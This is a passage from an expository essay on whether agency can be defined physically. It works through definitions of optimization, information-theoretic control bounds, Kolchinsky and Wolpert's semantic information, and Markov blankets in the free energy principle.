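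Another problem is that the target set is small only in certain variables, such as the ball's position, and the definition doesn't say how to choose them. Flint applies the definition to closed systems, where distinct microstates never merge, so a target set that received every microstate in the basin would have to be at least as large. The ball's range of positions can shrink only because friction heats the ground, whose atoms then have a wider range of possible motions.

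Flint also denies that we can always find a part that does the optimizing. No part of a tree makes the rest of it grow, and Flint thinks looking for one is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This may well be right about trees, but it means we can use the definition to detect optimization in the box without learning which things in it are agents.

Of Flint's concepts, *retargetability* comes closest to agency. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target and leave it just as robust. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable because a few memory cells determine where the vase goes. Similarly, a small change inside a thermostat can make it hold the room at another temperature. A ball in a valley isn't retargetable, and the freezing puddle doesn't seem to be either. Retargetability therefore separates these cases much better than the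 amount of entropy does, though it still requires a standard for what counts as a small change.

### Bottle caps and livers

Another family of definitions says that a system optimizes some quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), objects that a water bottle's cap would then be optimizing for water in the bottle, when it is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in. The cap also scores highly on the entropy criterion. A mole of water gains about 148 J/K when it evaporates at room temperature, so a cap that prevents evaporation keeps the water's entropy lower by nearly seven times the amount that freezing would reduce it.

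Some definitions avoid this counterexample. Flint's definition excludes the cap because water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Yudkowsky's excludes it because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than one that mentions goals. Filan accepts this and therefore adds a harder case, the human liver. A liver is too complicated to describe as simply as a cap, and without a working one, a person would earn no money. But it seems wrong to say the liver is optimizing its owner's bank balance.

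The comparison can also miss a real optimizer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go and choosing each move in order to win. Unknown to Filan, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind, ready to take over if the moves get bad or if Filan disappears. Removing Filan would improve that side's chances, so Filan fails the test despite trying to win. The result therefore depends on what would replace the system being tested.

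Filan concludes that a definition should refer to a system's internal workings, so that we could recognize an optimizer without watching it run. In a later review of the bottle-cap post, Filan describes agency as a mechanical fact about a system but knows of no definition that meets this standard.

### Reductions that depend on information

The demon's use of information is one such internal feature. The demon can sort molecules only because it measures them, whereas cold air freezes water without measuring anything. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates the difference with two ways of keeping out noise. Earplugs block whatever sound arrives, while noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound wave and play its inverse, so the headphones' internal state has high mutual information with the sound.

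Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much of a reduction in entropy has to come from information. An *open-loop* controller acts without measuring the system, like the earplugs, and a *closed-loop* controller uses feedback, like the headphones. Let $X$ be the system's state before the controller acts, $X'$ its state afterwards, and $C$ the state of the controller, which determines what it does. Then

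$$H(X) - H(X') \leq \Delta_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

where $\Delta_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction that any open-loop controller could achieve from any initial distribution. Each bit of information can therefore buy at most one bit of reduction beyond what is possible without looking.

There is a short proof. Consider only those cases in which the controller is in one particular state $c$. In all of them it does the same thing, so it is acting just like an open-loop controller, and entropy falls by at most $\Delta_{\text{open}}$. Averaging over the controller's states gives

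$$H(X|C) - H(X'|C) \leq \Delta_{\text{open}}$$

where $H(X|C)$ is the average entropy that $X$ still has once we know $C$. By definition, $H(X)$ exceeds $H(X|C)$ by $I(X;C)$. Since knowing $C$ cannot raise the average entropy of $X'$, $H(X')$ is at least $H(X'|C)$, and the bound follows.

A simple thermostat meets the bound exactly. Suppose a room is at 15 °C or 20 °C with equal probability, and a heater can add five degrees. If the heater is always on or always off, there are still two equally likely temperatures, and switching it at random increases the entropy, so $\Delta_{\text{open}}$ is zero. A thermostat that turns the heater on only when the room is cold always brings the room to 20 °C, which removes one bit of entropy using one bit of information. This is consistent with the air gaining 600 J/K on a cold evening, because the bit measures how much the temperature varies between evenings,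 while the 600 J/K concerns the motion of the molecules on a single evening.

The bound requires no information for freezing. Cold air will freeze the water whatever its state, so $\Delta_{\text{open}}$ already covers all 22 J/K. Touchette and Lloyd point out that information isn't needed if the available actions are dissipative, meaning they map many states of the system to fewer. In chaotic systems, by contrast, the dynamics drive nearby states apart. If every available action doubles the range of possible states at each step, $\Delta_{\text{open}}$ is minus one bit, and a controller needs at least one bit of information per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

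The bound can be quite loose. In a game from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a computer picks a random string of five bits and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs its own string. A player with no information can lower the entropy of the output from 5 bits to 4.94, and a player who sees the whole string can lower it to zero. A player who sees four of the bits can lower it to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17. But $\Delta_{\text{open}}$ is 1 bit here, because it has to allow for the most favorable initial distribution, in which the computer picks only 00000 or one other string that the player always guesses. From the entropies alone, we could therefore conclude only that the player who sees four bits has at least 1.17 bits of information.

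Having information also doesn't guarantee a reduction in entropy. A player who sees the whole string but enters the opposite of every bit will never guess right.

The main problem for a definition of agency is that $\Delta_{\text{open}}$ depends on a list of available actions. Suppose we give Maxwell's demon a button that freezes the gas. The largest open-loop reduction is now so big that the bound no longer requires the demon to have any information, even if the demon never presses the button and keeps sorting molecules as before.

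### The do-divergence theorem

The *do-divergence theorem* avoids this problem by comparing a controller with a blind version of itself, which performs the same actions equally often but without regard to what it observes. Call the observation $O$, the action $A$ and the outcome $X$. The probability of any combination of the three is

$$P[X,A,O] = P[X|A,O]\;P[A|O]\;P[O]$$

For the blind version, we replace $P[A|O]$ with $P[A]$:

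$$P[X,A,O\,|\,do(A)] = P[X|A,O]\;P[A]\;P[O]$$

The notation $do(A)$ marks an intervention, a hypothetical change that sets $A$ from outside and ignores its usual causes. (It is far from obvious what this means when the agent is itself part of the world.)

The theorem also uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

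It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. According to the theorem, the outcome can differ from the blind outcome by no more than the mutual information between action and observation:

$$D(P[X]\,\|\,P[X|do(A)]) \leq I(A;O)$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. Ignoring some of the variables never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. The divergence for $X$ alone is therefore at most the divergence for $X$, $A$ and $O$ together.
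2. The divergence for all three is the average of $\log_2 \frac{P[X|A,O]\,P[A|O]\,P[O]}{P[X|A,O]\,P[A]\,P[O]}$ over what actually happens. Two of the factors cancel, which leaves the average of $\log_2 \frac{P[A|O]}{P[A]}$.
3. That average is the mutual information $I(A;O)$.

Now let the controller be a demon that sorts $n$ molecules into the right half of a box. Let $O$ be the initial state of the molecules, $A$ the sequence in which the demon opens and closes the door, and $X$ the list of which half each molecule ends up in. The sighted demon puts every molecule on the right. If the door moves without regard to the molecules, each is equally likely to end up in either half, so the chance that all of them are on the right is $2^{-n}$. The divergence is

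$$D = \log_2 \frac{1}{2^{-n}} = n$$

The movements of the door must therefore share at least $n$ bits of information with the initial state of the gas. A cubic centimetre of air at room temperature contains about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ molecules, so sorting it would take about three billion gigabytes of information. The demon can gather this information over the whole run by watching only the small region around the door, so it doesn't have to know all of it at once. A less reliable demon that gets each molecule to the right-hand side with probability 0.9, independently of the others, needs at least 0.53 bits per molecule.

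The proof relies only on probability theory, so it avoids Earman and Norton's objection that the argument for Landauer's principle assumes the second law. But the theorem sets no minimum on the entropy produced by gathering or erasing information. A demon that could gather and erase its $n$ bits without producing any entropy would satisfy the theorem and still break the second law.

Unlike the earlier criteria, this one also applies to agents that raise entropy. The divergence measures any difference that observation makes to the outcome, so a poker player who uses information to become less predictable qualifies as an agent, just as a demon that sorts molecules does.

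The theorem also distinguishes the demon from freezing water. If we replaced the motions of the cold air's molecules with those from an unrelated but equally cold day, the water would still freeze, so the divergence is practically zero. But the thermostat meets the same condition as the demon. A heater that ran equally often but at random would leave the room at 15 °C a quarter of the time, at 20 °C half the time and at 25 °C the rest. The thermostat's room is always at 20 °C, which gives a divergence of one bit, again equal to the thermostat's information. Anyone who thinks a thermostat is too simple to be an agent will need a further condition.

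### Choosing the labels

The theorem applies only after someone has decided what counts as the observation, the action and the outcome, and this decision can change the result. Suppose that sugar is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a pool, and that a bacterium always swims to it. If the outcome is the bacterium's position, the divergence is zero, because a blind bacterium that swam left half the time would have the same distribution of positions. If the outcome is whether the bacterium has reached the sugar, the divergence is one bit. This second variable is a comparison between two positions, like $u$ in the two-bit version of Szilard's engine. There, $u$ seemed less natural than the molecule's own position, but here only the comparison shows what the bacterium is doing.

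Almost anything can also count as an agent if we choose the labels to suit. In Flint's valley, we can treat the side the ball is on as the observation and the direction in which the slope pushes it as the action. The slope pushes right when the ball is on the left and left when it is on the right, so action and observation share one bit. If the pushes came in random directions, the ball would be much less likely to settle at the bottom. With these labels, the slope passes the test as easily as the thermostat does.

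Even the freezing puddle can pass the test. If the action is the force that neighboring molecules exert on a given molecule, and the observation is that molecule's position, then scrambling the forces would prevent a crystal from forming. The puddle failed earlier only because we took the air's motion as the action.

One could try to exclude the slope by requiring a separate physical link between observation and action that could fail while everything else stayed the same. A thermostat meets this requirement because we can cut the wire between its sensor and its heater. The slope does not, because we can't stop it from responding to the ball's position without changing the shape of the valley or the laws of mechanics. But applying the requirement means first identifying the sensor, the link and the heater as separate parts, which again takes a partition. The requirement also treats the thermostat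 and the bacterium alike, even though a bacterium may starve if it can no longer find food, while a thermostat still exists after its wire is cut.

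## Can agents be picked out by the information that keeps them in existence?

Unlike a thermostat, a bacterium needs information to survive, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert build a theory on this kind of difference. They call any correlation between a system and its surroundings *syntactic information*, and the part that the system needs to keep existing *semantic information*. They propose that a physical system is an agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information.

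Kolchinsky and Wolpert want a definition of meaningful information that depends only on how a system and its surroundings behave from now on. Economists and engineers usually start from a goal, such as making money, and count information as meaningful if it helps to reach the goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that such information has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal, not for the system. Some philosophers of biology appeal to evolution instead. They say a small black spot in a frog's visual field stands for a fly because snapping at such spots fed the frog's ancestors. But this account doesn't cover anything that never evolved, and it makes meaning depend on the past.

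### Viability and scrambling

The theory starts with a world divided into a system $X$ and an environment $Y$, and a probability distribution $p(x_0,y_0)$ over their joint states at time zero. The laws of motion carry both forward to a later time $\tau$. The viability of the system is then the negative of its entropy:

$$V = -H(X_\tau)$$

The reason for this choice is that very few arrangements of matter are alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ possible arrangements of an *E. coli* cell's atoms makes a living cell. A high-entropy distribution is spread over too many arrangements to put much probability on such a small set. By their bound, if the entropy is within 4.6 million bits of its maximum, the atoms have at most about a 10% chance of forming a living cell.

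To find out whether information matters, we replace $p(x_0,y_0)$ with $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$. The same systems and the same environments occur equally often, but they are now matched at random. We then run the same laws of motion and compare:

$$\Delta V = H_{\text{scrambled}}(X_\tau) - H_{\text{actual}}(X_\tau)$$

This difference is the *value of information*. Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate it with three cases:

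- If we swap rocks between fields and wait a year, about as many crumble as would have crumbled anyway. The value is close to zero.
- If we swap hurricanes between different patches of the summertime Caribbean and wait an hour, they are about as strong as before. A hurricane needs warm water below it and cool air above it, but every patch has both, so the value is again low.
- Some birds hide food and remember where. If we swap them between forests and wait a year, many starve because their memories are of the wrong forest. The value is high.

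The value can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would live longer if its information were scrambled. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count this as an advantage of the theory, because philosophers generally hold that anything with meaning must be able to misrepresent the world.

### Separating meaningful bits from the rest

Suppose that a system knows which of two places contains food, and also has 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. Scrambling everything shows that some of the 1,001 bits matter, but not how many. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble the information partially. They coarse-grain the environment with a function $\phi(y)$, which gives the same value to states that the system is no longer allowed to tell apart. The system's state then depends on the environment only through $\phi$:

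$$\hat p(x_0\,|\,y_0) = p(x_0\,|\,\phi(y_0))$$

Nothing changes if $\phi$ gives every state a different value, and the scrambling is complete if it gives them all the same value. Among the functions in between, Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the one that destroys the most information while leaving viability at time $\tau$ unchanged. They call this the *optimal intervention*. The mutual information that remains after it is the amount of semantic information, which is one bit in the example.

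The optimal intervention also determines what a state of the system means. Its meaning is the probabilities it gives for different states of the environment once the correlations that don't help the system survive are removed. For the bird, these would be the likely locations of its food given the state of its memory. There can be more than one optimal intervention, however. An animal that knows about two equally good meals but has time to reach only one can lose the information about either meal without reducing its chances of survival. Whichever it loses, the same amount of semantic information remains, but the content is different.

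All of this concerns *stored* semantic information, which the system already has at time zero. A bacterium that follows a trail of sugar keeps acquiring information as it goes. For such cases Kolchinsky and Wolpert define *observed* semantic information, which replaces mutual information with transfer entropy:

$$T(Y_t \to X_{t+1}) = I(X_{t+1};Y_t\,|\,X_t)$$

This is the information that the environment's present state provides about the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state provides. The intervention now leaves the initial distribution unchanged and alters the dynamics so that the system responds only to the coarse-grained environment. The environment still responds to the system as before. Under full scrambling, a bacterium would still take readings and act on them, but the readings would be unrelated to where the sugar was.

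### A food-seeking agent

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's worked example is an agent on a strip of five locations. One unit of food is equally likely to be at any of them. The agent starts in the middle, at location 3, and knows exactly where the food is. It moves one location per step toward its target and eats if it comes within one location of the food. Its satiation level starts at five and drops by one at every step without a meal. The agent dies if the level reaches zero.

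Five equally likely locations make $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits of information. But food at 2, 3 or 4 is already within reach, so the agent doesn't need to tell these three apart. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end (probability 1/5), near the middle (3/5) or at the right end (1/5). The entropy of this distribution is

$$-\tfrac15\log_2\tfrac15 - \tfrac35\log_2\tfrac35 - \tfrac15\log_2\tfrac15 \approx 0.46 + 0.44 + 0.46 \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

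So about 59% of the agent's information is meaningful, a ratio that Kolchinsky and Wolpert call semantic efficiency.

After five steps, the value of the information is about 22.1 bits. Most of this comes from the chance that an agent with a random target starves. It starves only if the food is at one end (probability 2/5) and the target is neither that end nor the location next to it (3/5), which gives a probability of 6/25. Kolchinsky and Wolpert gave the dead state an internal entropy of 100 bits, because there are many more ways of being dead than alive, so a rough estimate of the contribution from starvation is 6/25 of 100 bits, or 24 bits.

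They then compare the benefit with the work needed to acquire the information. Acquiring a bit takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of work, which could instead have lowered the system's entropy by one bit. The benefit of the 2.32 bits is therefore $22.1/2.32 \approx 9.5$ times the minimum work needed to acquire them, a ratio they call the thermodynamic multiplier. In real life the ratio can be far larger. If a hamburger with a million joules of usable energy is in one of two places, an agent that has time to visit only one gains half a million joules on average from knowing which. At 300 K, that is enough to remove about $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ bits of entropy.

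Assigning 200 bits to death instead of 100 would roughly double both the 22.1 bits and the 9.5. The 1.37 bits would not change, because they depend only on which distinctions affect survival.

### Foragers, bacteria and planets

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a more realistic model. A forager crosses a two-dimensional field at constant speed, burning fuel. It senses food within a distance $R$, turns toward it, and eats any food within a shorter distance $r$. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime. Sowinski and colleagues added noise to the sensor instead of coarse-graining the environment, so the forager sets off in a slightly wrong direction. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels.

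A little noise had almost no effect on lifetime, but beyond a certain level lifetime fell quickly. The threshold follows from geometry. A forager that sets off at a small angle to its target still passes close enough to eat it, so each detection needs to supply only

$$\log_2 \frac{\pi}{\arcsin(r/R)}$$

bits. If the forager can sense ten times as far as it can reach, this is about five bits. The threshold stayed in the same place when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed and its way of searching, and the curve kept its shape when they replaced the average lifetime with the median or another percentile.

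In their formulas, semantic information also depends heavily on the surroundings. Where food is plentiful enough, a forager with a completely random sensor almost never dies, because it keeps finding food by chance. Scrambling its information then does not affect its survival. Similarly, a bacterium in a broth with sugar everywhere would have almost no semantic information about sugar, although its sensors and motors would still work normally. If semantic information defines agency, such a bacterium stops being an agent until the sugar runs low. Barandiaran and colleagues also let agency vary from one interaction to another, but they make it depend on what the system does, not on how much it needs to do it.

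Other researchers have applied the theory to bacteria that swim toward nutrients. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) reports a talk by Maurizio Magarini in which he said that the bacteria did not need the most mutual information to survive best, and that viability tracked transfer entropy more closely than mutual information. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) defines the semantic information in such a model as the lowest transfer entropy at which viability is not significantly reduced. Some tolerance is hard to avoid in a noisy simulation, but someone has to decide how large a loss of viability counts as significant.

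*Exo-Daisy World* (2024) treats the whole biosphere of a simplified planet as the agent. It finds a similar plateau and steep drop, but only as a correlation across simulations. The study did not scramble the information, so it can't show whether the information keeps the biosphere alive or is merely present when the biosphere is healthy. It therefore does not claim a strict semantic threshold.

### Searching for agents by maximization

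In all of these studies, someone separated the agent from the environment before calculating anything. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a search that would avoid this. It would score every combination of partition, timescale and initial distribution, and the highest-scoring combinations would identify the agents. They leave both the search and the choice of measure to future work.

Measuring the amount of semantic information can give very different results from measuring its value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also describe an agent that moves away from its target. It has 1.37 bits of semantic information, as much as the food-seeking agent, but the value of that information is −13.7 bits. A search for the largest *amount* of semantic information would rate the two agents equally. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026)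 makes a similar point by constructing controllers that have identical information profiles but opposite effects on the task.

A search for the largest *value* would tell the two agents apart, but it favors large collections. Two food-seeking agents on separate strips, described as one system, gain 44.2 bits from their information, twice as much as either gains alone. Every further agent raises the total, so in a box full of bacteria, the whole population would score highest. The thermodynamic multiplier avoids this bias because two agents gain twice as much from twice as much information. However, one agent, two agents and a thousand agents therefore all score 9.5, so the multiplier can't be used to choose between them. It also lowers the score of systems that hold useless information. The system with 1,001 bits would score 1,001 times higher if we drew its boundary to exclude the 1,000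 useless ones.

A search for agents could also maximize something other than semantic information. In *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) study how much work an agent can extract from an environment that reacts to the agent's actions. They find that agents that remember everything relevant to predicting their next observation are generally inefficient, and that efficient agents have to forget some of it. A search for the best predictors would therefore tend to find different agents than a search for the best extractors of work.

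### The gas scores higher than the demon

We can try the search by hand on the feedback step of Szilard's engine. The molecule's side $g$ and the demon's memory $m$ start random and equal, and feedback always brings $g$ to 0. If we take the gas as the system and the memory as its environment, the gas ends with zero entropy. If the information were scrambled, the gas would end with one bit of entropy, so the value of information is one bit. If we take the memory as the system, its entropy is one bit either way, so the value is zero. By this measure, the gas is the agent and the demon is part of its environment.

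The same thing happens with the thermostat that always brings a room to 20 °C. A mismatched thermostat would do no better than a heater that switches on at random, which leaves the room's temperature with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The information is therefore worth 1.5 bits to the room but nothing to the thermostat, whose stored reading has the same entropy in both cases.

The value of information measures which part benefits from a correlation, and that may not be the part that senses and acts. In a bird, the same body does both. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recognize that different parts can fill these roles, as in a person with an artificial pancreas, which measures blood glucose and delivers insulin. For such cases they suggest a separate measure, based on transfer entropy from the person to the device. But stored semantic information is based on mutual information, which has no direction, so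 the measure still assigns it to the gas and the room. Observed semantic information doesn't identify the demon either. It is zero for the gas, because the memory provides no information that the gas's own state doesn't, and zero for the demon, because the demon's entropy doesn't depend on whether its measurement was correct.

A demon that needed the work it extracted to stay in existence would score highly on this measure, perhaps rightly. The theory would then exclude ordinary demons and thermostats, because their continued existence doesn't depend on the information they use. It would still have to explain why the gas that the demon sorts and the room that the thermostat heats are not agents.

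With the given starting distribution, the value of information favors $g$ and $m$ over the other ways of describing the same two bits, which physics alone didn't do. The variables in each of the other two pairs start out independent, so they have no information to scramble. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose to search over starting distributions too. The law for $u$ and $m$ has the same form as the law for $g$ and $m$, so if $u$ and $m$ start out random and equal, $u$ also scores one bit, and the value of information no longer favors $g$ and $m$ over $u$ and $m$.

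### What the search may vary

Kolchinsky and Wolpert want to vary the initial distribution to find the conditions that a system is "best fit for", but this also finds conditions in which a hurricane looks like an agent. Their hurricane scored low because every part of the Caribbean in summer suits hurricanes. Suppose we include the whole Atlantic throughout the year, and wait several days instead of an hour. Hurricanes occur over warm water, so scrambling would put many of them over cold water, where they would fall apart, and the information in a hurricane's position would therefore have a high value.

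Even a rock can have a lot of stored semantic information. Suppose a boulder is about to land on one of two spots and, in our chosen distribution, the rock is always on the other. Scrambling this one bit would crush half of the rocks. The rock did nothing to produce this correlation, but stored semantic information doesn't depend on where a correlation came from. Observed semantic information would exclude this rock, since where the boulder will fall can already be inferred from the rock's position.

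The result also depends on the timescale. A food-seeking agent that finds nothing starves at the fifth step, so after four steps scrambling has not killed any agents. Within a few more steps every agent is dead, because there was only one unit of food. In between, the information has a large value. Maximizing over $\tau$ would find this brief period without anyone having to choose it, which is a point in favor of the method. It is less clear how to treat an animal that uses some information within a second and some within a year.

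Finally, the search needs a list of partitions to try. Kolchinsky and Wolpert assume that the boundary between system and environment stays fixed from time zero to $\tau$, although they suggest that moving boundaries might suit growing systems. If the system is a fixed set of molecules, even a thriving bacterium would seem to lose viability, because it keeps replacing its molecules. Searching over boundaries that can move in any way would avoid this problem, but the search would then include boundaries that follow whatever stays orderly.

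The maximum also does not always fall where we would expect. A related method does not consider survival and instead scores each candidate by how strongly its parts are integrated. In the models of *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018), the highest score sometimes goes to the agent and sometimes to the agent and its environment together, depending on the strength of their connections. LuValle and colleagues treat the boundary as part of the observer's description. They propose checking whether results hold across many plausible boundaries, which may be more realistic than finding a single best one.

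### Who chooses the viability function?

Even a successful search would have to start with a viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist supplies this function. They also say that their theory might therefore seem no better than one that assigns goals from outside, and they give three replies to this objection.

A viability function has to apply to every physical system, whether a rock, a human or a galaxy, whereas a goal such as making money applies only to a few. This requirement prevents people from choosing a new standard for each case. But mass also applies to every physical system, and nobody would define agents as things that use information to maintain their mass, so the choice of negative entropy needs a further argument. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that negative entropy has drawbacks. A system can have low entropy without being alive, and a rhinoceros that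 turned into a human would keep its entropy low without remaining a rhinoceros. Freezing also lowers entropy, so a bacterium that used its senses to find a place to freeze to death would gain viability by this measure.

They next reply that an agent with almost any goal has to exist to reach it, so viability captures what nearly all goals have in common. That seems right for most goals, but biology has important exceptions. Pacific salmon use information to find the streams where they spawn, and they die after spawning. Measured by its effect on survival, this information has negative value, and the salmon would count as misreading the world.

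The last reply is the most promising. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that one might derive the viability function from the dynamics, for example from the stable states (attractors) toward which a system and its environment tend. Later work presents this as settled. Sowinski, Kolchinsky and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined". *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025), which Kolchinsky also co-wrote, describes it as an emergent property of the dynamics, such as an agent's ability to avoid a "death-like attractor". But the forager's lifetime follows from the dynamics only after someone has decided that an empty fuel tank counts as death. By contrast, *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) defines semantic information as what a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence", which brings back the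 assigned goals that the theory was supposed to replace.

*Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) is the most detailed study of survival as a matter of dynamics. McShaffrey and Beer take the equations for a model cell, add limits on what the cell can survive, and calculate the exact surfaces that separate the starting states that lead to death from those that don't. One of their cells contains two chemicals and dies if the concentration of either falls below 0.1, or if the two together rise too high. From some starting states, the cell crosses the upper limit and dies, although the same equations without the limit would have carried it to a healthy stable state. The equations of motion therefore don't contain the limit, and McShaffrey and Beer had to add it. They also doubt that death is the same as reaching equilibrium, because an organism stops functioning long before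 it gets there.

A defender of the theory could reply that the upper limit stands in for physics that the model leaves out. A real cell with too much dissolved material swells and bursts, and a record of every particle would show it bursting. This is a good reply, and it suggests that a complete physical description contains all the events we would call deaths, but it doesn't tell us which events those are. When a bacterium divides, the original cell is gone. McShaffrey and Beer note that this is in a sense the end of the individual, yet biologists regard division as a success for the cell.

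*Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) avoids the problem by defining meaning without reference to survival. An observation has meaning relative to the internal model that an agent uses to predict its environment. But the agents in this theory observe without acting, and the theory assumes an agent that already has a model. If we instead ask whether something has survived, we have to be able to recognize it at a later time, which requires knowing where it ends and its surroundings begin.

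## Can an agent's boundary be read off the dynamics?

Several proposals try to calculate the boundary between a bacterium and the water around it from how parts of the world influence one another, so that nobody has to draw it. The best known uses a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside.

### A blanket in a small network

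The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with probabilities. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains them with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm example. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house. Movement can set off the alarm, and so can a power surge. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it hasn't gone off.

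In a network like this, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For movement, these are the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because, although it is independent of movement, learning about it changes the chance of movement once we know that the alarm went off. Suppose that movement and a surge each have a 10% chance, and that the alarm goes off whenever either happens. If the alarm goes off, the chance of movement rises to 53%. If we then learn that there was a surge, it falls back to 10%, and if we learn that there was none, it rises to 100%. Once we know all four variables in the blanket, learning about the two phone calls or John's tinnitus doesn't change the chance of movement.

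In general, a blanket $b$ separates an inside $z$ from an outside $s$ if

$$p(z,s\,|\,b) = p(z\,|\,b)\;p(s\,|\,b)$$

This means that $z$ and $s$ have no mutual information once we know $b$. The equation stays the same if we exchange $z$ and $s$, so we can't use it to identify which side is the system. It is also easy to satisfy, because every variable in the alarm network has a blanket. The blanket of Gloria's call, for example, contains only the alarm.

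### Friston's use of blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to mark off physical things, as part of a theory called the *free energy principle*. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, set out the version that Friston published in 2013. It divides the world into external variables $e$, sensory variables $s$, active variables $a$ and internal variables $i$, which change over time according to

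$$\frac{de}{dt} = f_e(e,s,a), \quad \frac{ds}{dt} = f_s(e,s,a), \quad \frac{da}{dt} = f_a(s,a,i), \quad \frac{di}{dt} = f_i(s,a,i)$$

plus random noise. The external variables don't appear in the equation for the internal ones, or the other way round, so each side can affect the other only through $s$ and $a$. In a bacterium, the sensory variables might describe the receptors on its surface, and the active ones the motors that turn its flagella.

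Friston argues that, given this structure and some further assumptions, the internal variables will look as if they are inferring what is outside. They will appear to minimize *free energy*, an upper limit on how surprising the sensory states are under a model of the environment. If the argument worked, sensing, acting and something like belief would all follow from a single condition on the dynamics.

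However, the principle covers far more than agents. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* applies it to anything that physically exists. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) argues that every living system has a blanket and that many small blankets can assemble into a larger one. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, which Friston co-wrote, describes blankets within blankets almost without end and calls their boundaries "essentially relative and variable". Searching the sealed box for blankets would therefore find the bacterium, many of its parts and the rock, and we would still need another way to tell which of them are agents.

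### A feature of the model or of the world

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this literature confuses two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is part of a model, and someone using the model can use it to work out which variables to ignore. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. Finding a Pearl blanket doesn't establish that there is a Friston blanket, because a model's blankets depend on which variables it includes. In the alarm network, for example, the alarm's blanket includes movement. If we leave movement out and let the burglar and the cat trigger the alarm directly, the blanket includes the burglar and the cat instead, although nothing in the house has changed. Bruineberg and colleagues allow that a blanket might mark a real boundary, but they argue that showing this requires philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't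 supply.

Their article appeared with several replies. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but think the distinction is too sharp, because there is a continuum between treating blankets as useful tools and treating them as real boundaries. Spector and Graham (2022) object that the free energy principle doesn't specify which variables to use, whether large-scale or microscopic. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) points out that someone who wants to predict the effects of their actions needs a representation of their own boundary, and concludes that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder".

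That conclusion seems too strong for the sealed box. If we take the particles' positions and velocities as the variables, we don't have to decide whether to include a cat. But a blanket, like mutual information, also requires a probability distribution. If we treat the file's single history as certain, every set of variables is trivially a blanket for every other. So a blanket can be a fact about the world only relative to a set of possible histories.

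### Influence and independence are different conditions

Biehl and colleagues found that the free energy literature defines blankets in two ways. In one, the inside and the outside don't directly influence each other, as in Friston's equations. In the other, they are statistically independent once we know the present state of the boundary. Biehl and colleagues prove with counterexamples that neither condition implies the other.

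A system of three variables shows how the first can hold without the second. The boundary $b$ drives both the inside $x$ and the outside $y$, which have no effect on each other:

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -b, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + cb, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + cb$$

Each variable also receives independent noise of the same strength. In the steady state, the correlation between $x$ and $y$ for a known present value of $b$ is

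$$\frac{c^2}{4+c^2}$$

With $c = 2$ this is 0.5, so the inside and the outside still share about 0.21 bits. This is because both respond to the value $b$ had a moment ago, which can't be fully recovered from its present value.

For the opposite case, we need only two variables that push each other in opposite directions:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + ky, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y - kx$$

With equal noise, $x$ and $y$ are statistically independent at every moment in the steady state, however large $k$ is. Someone who looked only at the steady-state distribution would conclude that a perfect boundary separates them, even though they constantly act on each other.

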